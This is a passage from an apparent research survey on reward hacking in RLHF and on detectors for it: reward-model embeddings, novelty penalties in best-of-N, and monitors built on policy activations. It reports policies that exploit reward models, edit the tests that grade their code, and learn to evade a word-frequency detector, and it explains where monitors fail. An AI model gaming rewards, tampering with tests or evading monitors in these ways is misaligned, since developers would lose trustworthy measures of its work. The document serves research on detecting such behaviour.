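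They also use Mahalanobis distance to keep only samples within a high-probability region, so that the distribution of the remaining samples is closer to normal. This filter removes unusual but legitimate responses, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The chi-squared test's nominal one percent false-alarm rate may therefore not hold for a policy's unfiltered responses.

### A policy judged by its own penalty

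The penalty reduced the share of outliers, as expected, because the policy was trained to keep its distance small. The low share shows that the optimization worked, but it would be just as low if the policy had replaced distant exploits with nearby ones.

Comparisons between reward models have a related weakness. For some of the alternatives, including ensembles, the researchers checked for exploitation only by looking for outliers in InfoRM's embedding, citing the cost of other evaluations. Much of the evidence that exploits are outliers also comes from policies trained against an ordinary reward model rather than InfoRM. Training a policy against InfoRM's own score might produce different exploits, which would be a harder test of the detector. A little evidence comes from policies trained with InfoRM, which still produced some exploits on safety prompts, and these were also outliers.

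GPT-4's judgements of overall quality, which do not depend on the embedding, favoured the penalty. The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and the penalty against policies trained with InfoRM alone. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | Helpfulness prompts: wins, losses (%) | Safety prompts: wins, losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2, 24.2 | 39.2, 16.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8, 20.8 | 43.6, 17.9 |
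| Mistral 7B | 31.5, 19.4 | 42.0, 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5, 28.1 | 34.8, 19.6 |

The distance penalty helped most on safety prompts, where some reward hacking remained with InfoRM alone. On these prompts, the Llama 3 and Qwen policies trained with InfoRM alone had lost slightly more often than they won against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and the usual penalty for drift. With the distance penalty added, both won more often than they lost. On helpfulness prompts, where GPT-4 had found no remaining exploits, the improvement was mostly small.

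The share of outliers also helped guide training decisions. It rose late in training when $\beta$ or $\gamma$ was below 0.1, the value GPT-4's judgements also favoured for each. GPT-4 judged policies trained against an ordinary reward model to be substantially better when training stopped as the share began to rise. So distance in InfoRM's embedding tracks a real loss of quality. But GPT-4 both identified the exploits and judged the policies, so any fault it tends to overlook would be missing from both kinds of evidence.

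### When the pressure moves to another feature

If a penalty closed off the conspicuous exploits, the policy might turn to others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a developer corrects a reward model's preference for one feature. They call the failure reward bias substitution when the correction reduces the targeted bias but the policy starts to exploit a different feature that is correlated with it.

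In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}.$$

They trained with four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$. The table compares the starting value of 0 with the strongest penalty, 8. "Confidence" is the confidence the policy expressed in its answers, and its AUROC measures how well it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

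| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

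Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since hedges take up tokens and a per-token penalty discourages them even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. Trivia accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose, which suggests that shortening answers directly caused some of the harm, perhaps by leaving less room to work toward the answer. The experiment clearly shows damage on a measure that nobody had targeted, but gives weaker evidence of what caused it.

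The theoretical argument is more general. Developers usually estimate a bias on a fixed set of responses and check the correction on a similar set, but the policy then produces its own responses. One published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across responses to many prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a policy chooses between, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of these the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

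There is a proof that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every response. The proof uses four cases that look identical on the fixed set and differ only in the starting policy. In the first, the correction succeeds cleanly. In the second, it improves quality but shifts another bias. In the third, it lowers quality and shifts a bias, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting any bias. Comparing policies trained with and without the correction distinguishes these cases, but requires a measure of true quality and a list of the other features to watch. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded cleanly.

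InfoRM's penalty restrains movement in 128 or more dimensions, so the theorem about correcting a single feature does not apply to it directly. But the same pressure exists, because a penalty on distance in any fixed feature space favours exploits that gain the most reward for the least movement in that space. Suppose one kind of exploit gains 3 points of reward at an added distance of 40, and another gains 2 points at an added distance of 5. The first earns more without a penalty, but with $\gamma$ at 0.1 their net gains are −1 and 1.5, so training favours the second.

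An exploit that shares an embedding with a good answer requires no extra movement at all. The standard formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\tau$ shows what happens to it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. The exploit and the good answer have the same $r$ and the same $D$, so the exponential raises or lowers their probabilities by the same factor. If the initial policy produced three good answers for every such exploit, the optimized policy does too, however large $\gamma$ is. Without a drift penalty, nothing in the objective holds the ratio at three to one, and the policy can settle on whichever response is easier to learn.

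Correcting for more features reduces the opportunity for substitution but does not eliminate it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses an idea related to InfoRM's to remove several complex biases, not only length, from a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues caution that even a correction that covers many features and is tested on the policy's own responses can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

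They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery in the policy's responses, alongside accuracy, and repeating the test with different starting policies. InfoRM is a good candidate for this test. Policies trained with it wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and the distance penalty shortened them further. GPT-4 did not judge the shorter answers worse, but in the Llama experiment shorter answers came with more confidence and less accuracy. Asking InfoRM's policies the same trivia questions, with and without the distance penalty, would show whether they also become more confident and less accurate.

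## Learning to predict a reward model's hidden layer

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary responses to predict one of a reward model's hidden layers. They treat the network's error on a new response as a sign of novelty and subtract it from the reward model's score. This greatly reduced reward hacking on school arithmetic problems, but much of the gain may come from favouring answers in the expected format.

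### Why more candidates can give worse answers

The test case was best-of-N sampling, which optimizes against a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose that one response in 200 is an exploit that outscores every good answer, and that the reward model judges the other 199 correctly. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is an exploit is 2 percent. With 512 candidates, it is 92 percent. Best-of-N selects an exploit whenever one is present. It can return a particular response up to N times as often as the policy would write it, so rare errors can become common. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small average error on the policy's ordinary responses does not prevent this, and that performance degrades once N passes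 a threshold.

One remedy is a smaller N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if responses are judged by how often they beat an ordinary response. Both papers also propose rules that limit how far selection can depart from the policy's usual output. These rules don't use a feature space, so feature collapse cannot affect them. Yu and colleagues object that such rules are too conservative because they hold back unusual good answers along with exploits.

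The problem also occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing the highest-scoring of N possible robot actions increasingly favours overestimated ones as N grows. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

### Prediction error as a penalty

The method adapts a technique for encouraging exploration. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave game-playing agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They fixed a network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its outputs in the situations the agent had met. The bonus was the second network's prediction error, which tends to be larger in situations unlike the ones it was trained on. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation,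 Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) connects such errors to disagreement within an ensemble, in the idealized case of infinitely wide networks.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same error can work as a penalty. Earlier results suggested that it distinguished familiar actions from novel ones too poorly. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) revisited those results in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and found that the real obstacle was that the policy could not learn to reduce the penalty. They solved this problem by changing how the random network combines its inputs. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it only ranks finished responses.

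Yu and colleagues replace the random network with part of the reward model. The policy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, first answers questions from the training portion of GSM8K. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each answer into a set of activations $T(x,y)$, and a smaller network $P$ learns to predict them by minimizing the squared error. This takes at most 5,000 answers and no labels. At test time, the system returns the candidate with the highest value of

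$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

after rescaling the score and the error to have mean 0 and variance 1. In the reported experiments, $\lambda$ works as a share: 0 means the score alone, 1 means the novelty signal alone, and 0.8 gave the best results.

As with InfoRM's detector, "familiar" here means typical of the policy's outputs, not of the reward model's training data. The reward model was a DeBERTa network from OpenAssistant. If it was *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), OpenAssistant trained it on summaries, answers to web questions, synthetic instructions and dialogue, with no dedicated mathematics dataset. In that case, even an ordinary GSM8K solution may have been unlike the reward model's training data, but the penalty would treat it as familiar.

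### Accuracy with and without the penalty

The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Test set | Reward model alone (%) | Novelty signal alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
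| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Without the penalty, accuracy at the best N was 79.3 percent, so the gain over well-tuned best-of-N is about 3 points. But finding the best N requires questions with known answers, and the penalty makes the choice of N much less important.

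The reward model contributed little. The novelty signal alone did almost as well as the two combined on GSM8K, and better on the other two sets. Selecting by novelty alone returns the candidate most like the policy's usual answers to school arithmetic. This could favour correct answers because a competent policy gives the right answer more often than it makes any particular mistake. A majority vote among the candidates uses the same regularity without a second network. Yu and colleagues compared their method with three other selection rules, but not with majority voting.

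### The right answer or the right form

The policy was prompted to end its response with four hash signs and a number. In one published example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem is to find the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's. The response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 worked through the problem at length, but it halved the wrong number, answered 50 instead of 100 and left out the hash signs. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place.

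Two further examples each compare two responses to the same question. In the first, one response miscalculates the interest on a loan, and in the second, one response counts the birds from a two-day total twice. Both of these responses got high rewards but lack the required last line. The responses that the novelty signal preferred were correct and had that line. Correctness and form coincide in every published example, so the examples cannot show whether the predictor detected correctness or form.

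According to an appendix, most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer but some break the required format, and the novelty signal at least filters those out. Filtering them out would raise measured accuracy only if the grader marked misformatted answers wrong. In that case, format alone could produce an effect of the observed size. For example, if 80 percent of the selected answers were correct, 11 percent of all selected answers lacked the last line, and correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to lack it, measured accuracy would be 71.2 percent.

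The other two test sets support this reading. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so guessing would score far above 1.7 percent. A score that low suggests that the grader often could not extract an answer. A predictor trained on school arithmetic also has little basis for judging the reasoning in a logic puzzle, but it could recognize a familiar layout.

On MATH-500, no method scored above 13.6 percent. Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3-billion-parameter version used here, reports 48.0 percent for that version on the larger MATH collection. Random sampling and a length limit may explain part of the difference. But the instruction to end with a number also suits MATH poorly, because many of its answers are fractions or algebraic expressions.

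A wrong answer in the right format would probably get only a small penalty, because Yu and colleagues did not remove wrong answers from the predictor's training data. Meta reports 77.7 percent accuracy on GSM8K for this policy, so perhaps a fifth or more of the training answers were wrong, many of them presumably in the required format. The predictor learned to treat them as ordinary, much as Balachandran's document detector did with memos. It might still detect unusual mistakes, but only the reward model could reject common ones.

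The method's best GSM8K result, 82.6 percent, is higher than Meta's figure, which weakly suggests that the method also improved the answers themselves. The comparison is rough because Meta used a different prompt with eight worked examples. A cleaner test would discard every misformatted candidate and then compare selection with and without the penalty.

### What the predictor should predict

Yu and colleagues also ran the GSM8K test with a random target network, as in the original exploration method. The table again gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

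| Weight on novelty ($\lambda$) | Target: reward model's layers (%) | Target: random network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9, 71.2 | 78.9, 71.2 |
| 0.4 | 80.3, 76.0 | 78.5, 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1, 81.0 | 78.1, 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3, 79.8 | 77.0, 72.9 |

The random target slightly reduced the decline at large N but also lowered the peak. A random network has not been trained to discard anything, so avoiding that kind of collapse is evidently not enough for measuring novelty in a separate feature space. The features must also make important differences stand out, and in random features a harmless change of wording can be as large as a change of meaning.

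Yu and colleagues conclude that the method works specifically because its target comes from the reward model. But the random network lacked both the reward model's pretraining on a large body of text and its training on preferences. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit pretrained features in general.

The decisive comparison would use the same ten layers of DeBERTa before preference training. The paper reports neither this comparison nor a test with any other pretrained network that is not a reward model. If the untuned layers worked as well, developers could measure novelty in features that preference training has not altered. If they worked much worse, preference training would have added something the detector depends on, which would weaken the objection from feature collapse.

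Yu and colleagues also tried no layer beyond the tenth as the predictor's target, though the large version of DeBERTa has 24. On a subset of 100 problems, accuracy with the most candidates rose from 77 percent when the target was layer 2 to 84 percent when it was layer 10. If later layers lose features, as the proposal to read earlier layers of image classifiers assumes, this improvement should reverse at some depth.

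### A predictor that fits too well

The more accurate predictors were worse at detecting novel responses. Networks with the same kind of layers as the reward model reached a prediction loss of 0.127, while the simplified ones reached between 0.242 and 0.281. Accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 percent with the accurate predictors and 81.3 to 82.2 percent with the simplified ones. Yu and colleagues explain that an accurate predictor also reproduces the reward model's features on novel responses, which leaves little error to detect. The differences are small, and among the simplified predictors a higher loss did not consistently go with higher accuracy. The network's design may therefore matter as much as how closely it fits the reward model's features.

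This result suggests that the method could sometimes detect an exploit even after feature collapse. The ceiling set by total variation distance applies to detectors whose only input is the embedding, but the predictor takes the response itself as input. In the running example, suppose the target keeps how well supported a response sounds, $a$, and drops its correctness, $b$. A perfect predictor outputs $a$ and makes no error on any response. But because $a$ and $b$ are strongly correlated in ordinary responses, an imperfect predictor could output $0.9a + 0.1b$ and still fit well, with an average squared error of 0.002. Its squared error is 0 for the good answer at (2, 2) and 0.16, or 80 times the average, for the exploit at (2, −2).

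The exploit stands out only because this predictor happened to rely on correctness, which the training does not ensure. A predictor that inferred $a$ from length or vocabulary instead could make the same error on both responses.

### A theorem for a simpler case

Yu and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method beats best-of-N. They represent responses as points drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum of features in a small subspace $V$, and the reward model has the right weights there but also responds to irrelevant directions outside $V$. If $\rho$ is the standard deviation of this irrelevant part of the score divided by that of the true reward, best-of-N obtains a fraction

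$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the true reward that perfect selection would obtain. When the two parts vary equally, this is 71 percent. With a suitable penalty for movement outside $V$, the fraction approaches 100 percent as N grows.

The theorem's setting differs from the experiments in important ways. The fraction for best-of-N does not depend on N, so the true reward of best-of-N keeps rising as N grows and never shows the decline that the method is meant to prevent. The target is a random network, the version that did poorly on GSM8K. The predictor also trains only on responses inside $V$, whereas in the experiments it trained on the policy's own responses. If the theorem's linear predictor did the same, it would learn every direction in which those responses vary, including those outside $V$, and its error would be zero on all of them.

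In the theorem, the reward model makes mistakes because its embedding contains irrelevant features, whereas under feature collapse it makes mistakes because the embedding lacks a relevant one.

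## Using the policy's hidden states in place of the reward model's

The policy computes activations, or hidden states, for every token it generates, so a developer already has a second feature space in which to measure novelty. These hidden states may contain features that the reward model lost, because the policy learned to predict the next token, which takes information that isn't needed to predict preferences.

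Suppose a mathematics problem comes with an identification number that is also the answer, and the policy copies it while writing plausible working. A reward model that responds only to the final answer and the appearance of the working could give this response the same embedding as an honest solution. But the policy must represent the number somewhere to copy it.

The argument is weaker when the policy has learned something false. If it learned the wrong date, for example, its activations when giving that date may not differ from those for a correct one. No embedding can exceed the limit on what is detectable from the responses themselves, but the policy's activations may come closer to that limit than the reward model's embedding does.

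### A reward model that reads the policy's activations

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's activations into the reward model. Their method, R2M, adds an attention layer that compares the reward model's last-token embedding $H$ with the policy's last-layer activations at every token. The layer returns a weighted average of those activations, converted to the same size as $H$. Calling this $\hat H$, the head computes the score from

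$$\omega H + (1-\omega)\hat H,$$

where $\omega$ starts near 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7.

After each policy update, R2M retrains the attention layer and the head but leaves the rest of the reward model fixed. It uses no new human judgements. Among several responses to the same prompt, it treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, this retraining tends to make the model overrate it further.

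To justify using the policy's activations, Huang and colleagues compared exploits with normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight exploits and eight normal responses. They averaged each response's last-layer activations over its tokens and measured the cosine similarity between responses. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploits, 0.75 between two normal responses, and 0.45 between an exploit and a normal response.

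These averages are encouraging for a distance detector. They imply that another normal response would have a similarity of about 0.85 to the mean of eight normal responses, while an exploit would have a similarity of about 0.51. Topic can't explain the gap, because all sixteen responses answer the same prompt. But the averages don't show how much individual responses vary, so an AUROC can't be calculated from them.

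The exploits may also have been easy to recognize. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. Such responses share many words, so almost any text embedding would place them close together. The reward model must have represented apologies in order to reward them, so these responses are extreme on a feature it kept, like the response at (6, 0) in the running example.

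R2M improved the resulting policies. The table gives results with one reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates for a Llama 3 8B policy on AlpacaEval 2. The summary figures are win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4.

| Reward model | Chat (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Head retrained, without policy activations | 31.0 | 66.9 |
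| R2M without retraining | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Retraining the head alone improved results on chat but worsened them on summaries, while R2M improved both. Replacing the policy's activations with random noise lowered the chat result to 25.4 percent, so the activations were useful. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent with a Qwen policy and 78.6 percent with the Llama policy.

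But the noise control can't show whether the activations had to come from the policy. Activations from any second language model given the same response might have helped as much, and a frozen model would be simpler to use. Huang and colleagues also prove that R2M has a lower upper bound on its error than an ordinary reward model, but they assume that the combined embedding is at least partly aligned with an ideal one, which is most of what they needed to show.

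R2M's gains show only that policy activations can help a reward model rank responses. R2M does not detect novelty, since it computes no distance and flags no responses.

### Monitors trained on labelled exploits

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) use policy activations to detect reward hacking. They fine-tuned one version each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B on ordinary instructions, and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game a stated scoring rule.

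They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in each of the last four layers, which represents the activations as combinations of a few features from a set of 8,000. They compressed these features with principal component analysis and trained a linear classifier on the result to predict which of the two versions had produced a token. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5. It can run while the policy is still generating the response.

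They tested the monitor on versions fine-tuned with 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent exploits, which it was not trained on. They used GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as ground truth and scored the monitor by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixed versions. On the versions trained only on exploits, it was 0.90 for Falcon, 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen.

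F1 can be high even if a monitor cannot tell exploits from honest answers. If 82 percent of the Falcon version's answers were exploits, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.90. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) points out that the training labels identify the version of the model, not what it did in a particular answer, so the monitor could have learned to recognize traces of the fine-tuning data that appear in every answer, honest or not.

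The results also show only limited transfer. The method worked on three models, but each had its own monitor, so this doesn't show that a monitor for one model works on another. All the exploits came from the same dataset.

Some evidence suggests that a labelled monitor can recognize new kinds of exploit. *U-Space* (2026) builds a direction in activation space from matched pairs of exploits and honest responses, also from School of Reward Hacks. In three recent models, this direction separated exploits from honest responses even for methods of cheating that were not used to build it. But every prompt in this dataset states how the response will be scored, so the methods have more in common than two unrelated exploits would. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets, cautions that a strong result on one dataset is limited evidence of success on data from another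 source.

Jiang and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on how an exploit is defined. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, including some tasks where the model could edit the tests that graded its code. They trained some detectors to flag all shortcuts and others to flag only successful ones, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The first group distinguished shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.998. The second group's AUROCs ranged from 0.133 to 0.650, and most of these detectors rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Fewer than 3 percent of the shortcuts in the training data for these tasks had succeeded, so the detectors learned from the rest to treat tampering as normal.

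The policy's activations were also not essential in this case. A monitor using them alone reached an AUROC of 0.987 across all tasks, while a simple classifier using 22 features of the finished files reached 0.985. Combining both kinds of evidence gave 0.997. The activations helped most when the model could not edit the tests and had to cheat within its own code.

### When the reference set goes out of date

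Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, so the same text produces different hidden states as training goes on. This is a problem for a distance detector that uses the policy's features, but not for one that uses the features of a fixed reward model. Huang and colleagues passed identical responses through a policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 and found clear differences between the resulting hidden states.

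Even a small shift in the embeddings can make a distance useless for detecting novelty. Suppose training moves the embedding of every text by half a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary response from the old reference set then rises from 4,096 to 5,120 on average. The standard deviation of this squared distance was about 90 before the shift, so nearly every response would look extremely novel even though the text had not changed.

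One solution is to pass the reference texts through the current policy again and refit the mean and covariance. This makes the comparison fair, but it has to be repeated throughout training, and training could still remove the feature that the detector relies on. If the distance also serves as a penalty, the policy might lower it by changing its activations instead of its responses.

A frozen copy of the initial policy avoids these problems. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty already runs such a copy on every response to compare word probabilities, so collecting its activations would add little computation. But the copy is a fixed language model like those in the earlier tests on text, so it may have the same difficulty with new kinds of response to familiar prompts.

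With a copy of the policy, the hidden states come from reading the finished response rather than from writing it. This did not hurt classification in experiments by Jiang and colleagues. When Qwen3-8B processed its finished code a second time, a classifier using the resulting activations reached an AUROC of 0.998, slightly higher than with activations recorded during writing. That classifier was also trained with labels, so a distance computed without them might still miss the difference.

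Monitors trained on labelled examples seem to tolerate changes in the policy better than a distance measure would. Jiang and colleagues trained the coding policy with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a multiple of a monitor's score between 0 and 1. The monitor's input was the policy's activations, which changed during training. In one set of runs, cheating accounted for 81.6 percent of passing solutions without the penalty and 2.7 percent with a multiplier of 10. A multiplier of 0.5 had almost no effect, because a cheating solution that passed still received a reward of at least 0.5, more than an honest solution that failed.

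In another run, the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies, and the policy learned to evade it. By step 240, the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. A monitor of the policy's activations that was not used in training still flagged 96 percent of them. This kind of monitor detects particular patterns learned from labels, so changes elsewhere in the activations affect it less than they affect a distance summed over every direction.

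### Detection without labelled exploits

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the Mahalanobis distance in a language model's own activations as an anomaly detector, fitted without examples of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named characters from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when it named characters from another. They fitted the detector to easy questions with characters from the first group, then tested it on harder questions with new names from both groups.

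The average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. Llama had learned the faulty rules for questions about city populations and text sentiment, but the average AUROC across all detectors was close to chance on these tasks, at 0.494 and 0.528 respectively. No detector worked for every model and task.

These figures may be too optimistic for exploits, because the names in the prompt indicated which rule the model would follow, and a policy that exploits a reward model usually has no such cue in its prompt. The distance detected the faulty mode slightly better when both rules gave the same answer (0.828 for Mistral) than when they gave different ones (0.790), so it must have been responding largely to the mode and not to wrong answers.

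Another detector also used unlabelled test examples, giving extra weight to directions in which they varied more than the trusted examples. This raised the average AUROC to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The method would be practical during reinforcement learning, which produces many unlabelled responses. It would work best when exploits were common enough to affect the overall variation.

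No research from 2026 seems to directly test whether plain distance, measured in a policy's own activations or in a frozen general-purpose text embedding, can detect the policy's exploits. The closest test clusters responses instead. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems whose answers were disguised as problem numbers, much like the example at the start of this section. They counted a correct response as an exploit if the policy failed when they changed the number to a wrong answer.

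They split responses into two clusters using text embeddings, the policy's hidden states, or "gradient fingerprints". A gradient fingerprint is a compressed record of how the policy's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. A language model standing in for an expert then read 16 responses near the centre of each cluster and decided which cluster contained the exploits.

Text embeddings and hidden states both gave some useful separation, but gradient fingerprints did better at most stages of training. They also did better than a linear classifier trained on labeled hidden states. This weakens the case for hidden states, because the policy had to represent the number to copy it, yet the copying was not easy to detect from the layers used.

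Clustering also differs from novelty detection in that it can separate exploits from honest responses only when a batch contains enough of both. Wang and colleagues found that even gradient fingerprints became less accurate once exploits made up more than 90 percent of responses. Measuring each response's distance from trusted responses could in principle flag the first exploit to appear, or a batch that contained only exploits.

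Other signals need no labels but are less specific. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks a quantity called energy loss in the policy's final layer and reports that an excessive increase often coincides with reward hacking. But energy loss increased after reinforcement learning in every model and dataset tested, so a developer would have to decide how large an increase is excessive.

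A developer could also train a new network to distinguish the optimized policy's responses from the initial policy's. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the network pick out the one response in a set that came from the optimized policy. Unlike preference training, this task rewards the network for representing any difference that optimization has made common, including errors that no rater noticed. The labels require no human annotation, because the developer knows which policy wrote each response. However, the network cannot distinguish harmful changes from improvements, so *IR³* uses a small set of known exploits to identify the harmful ones.
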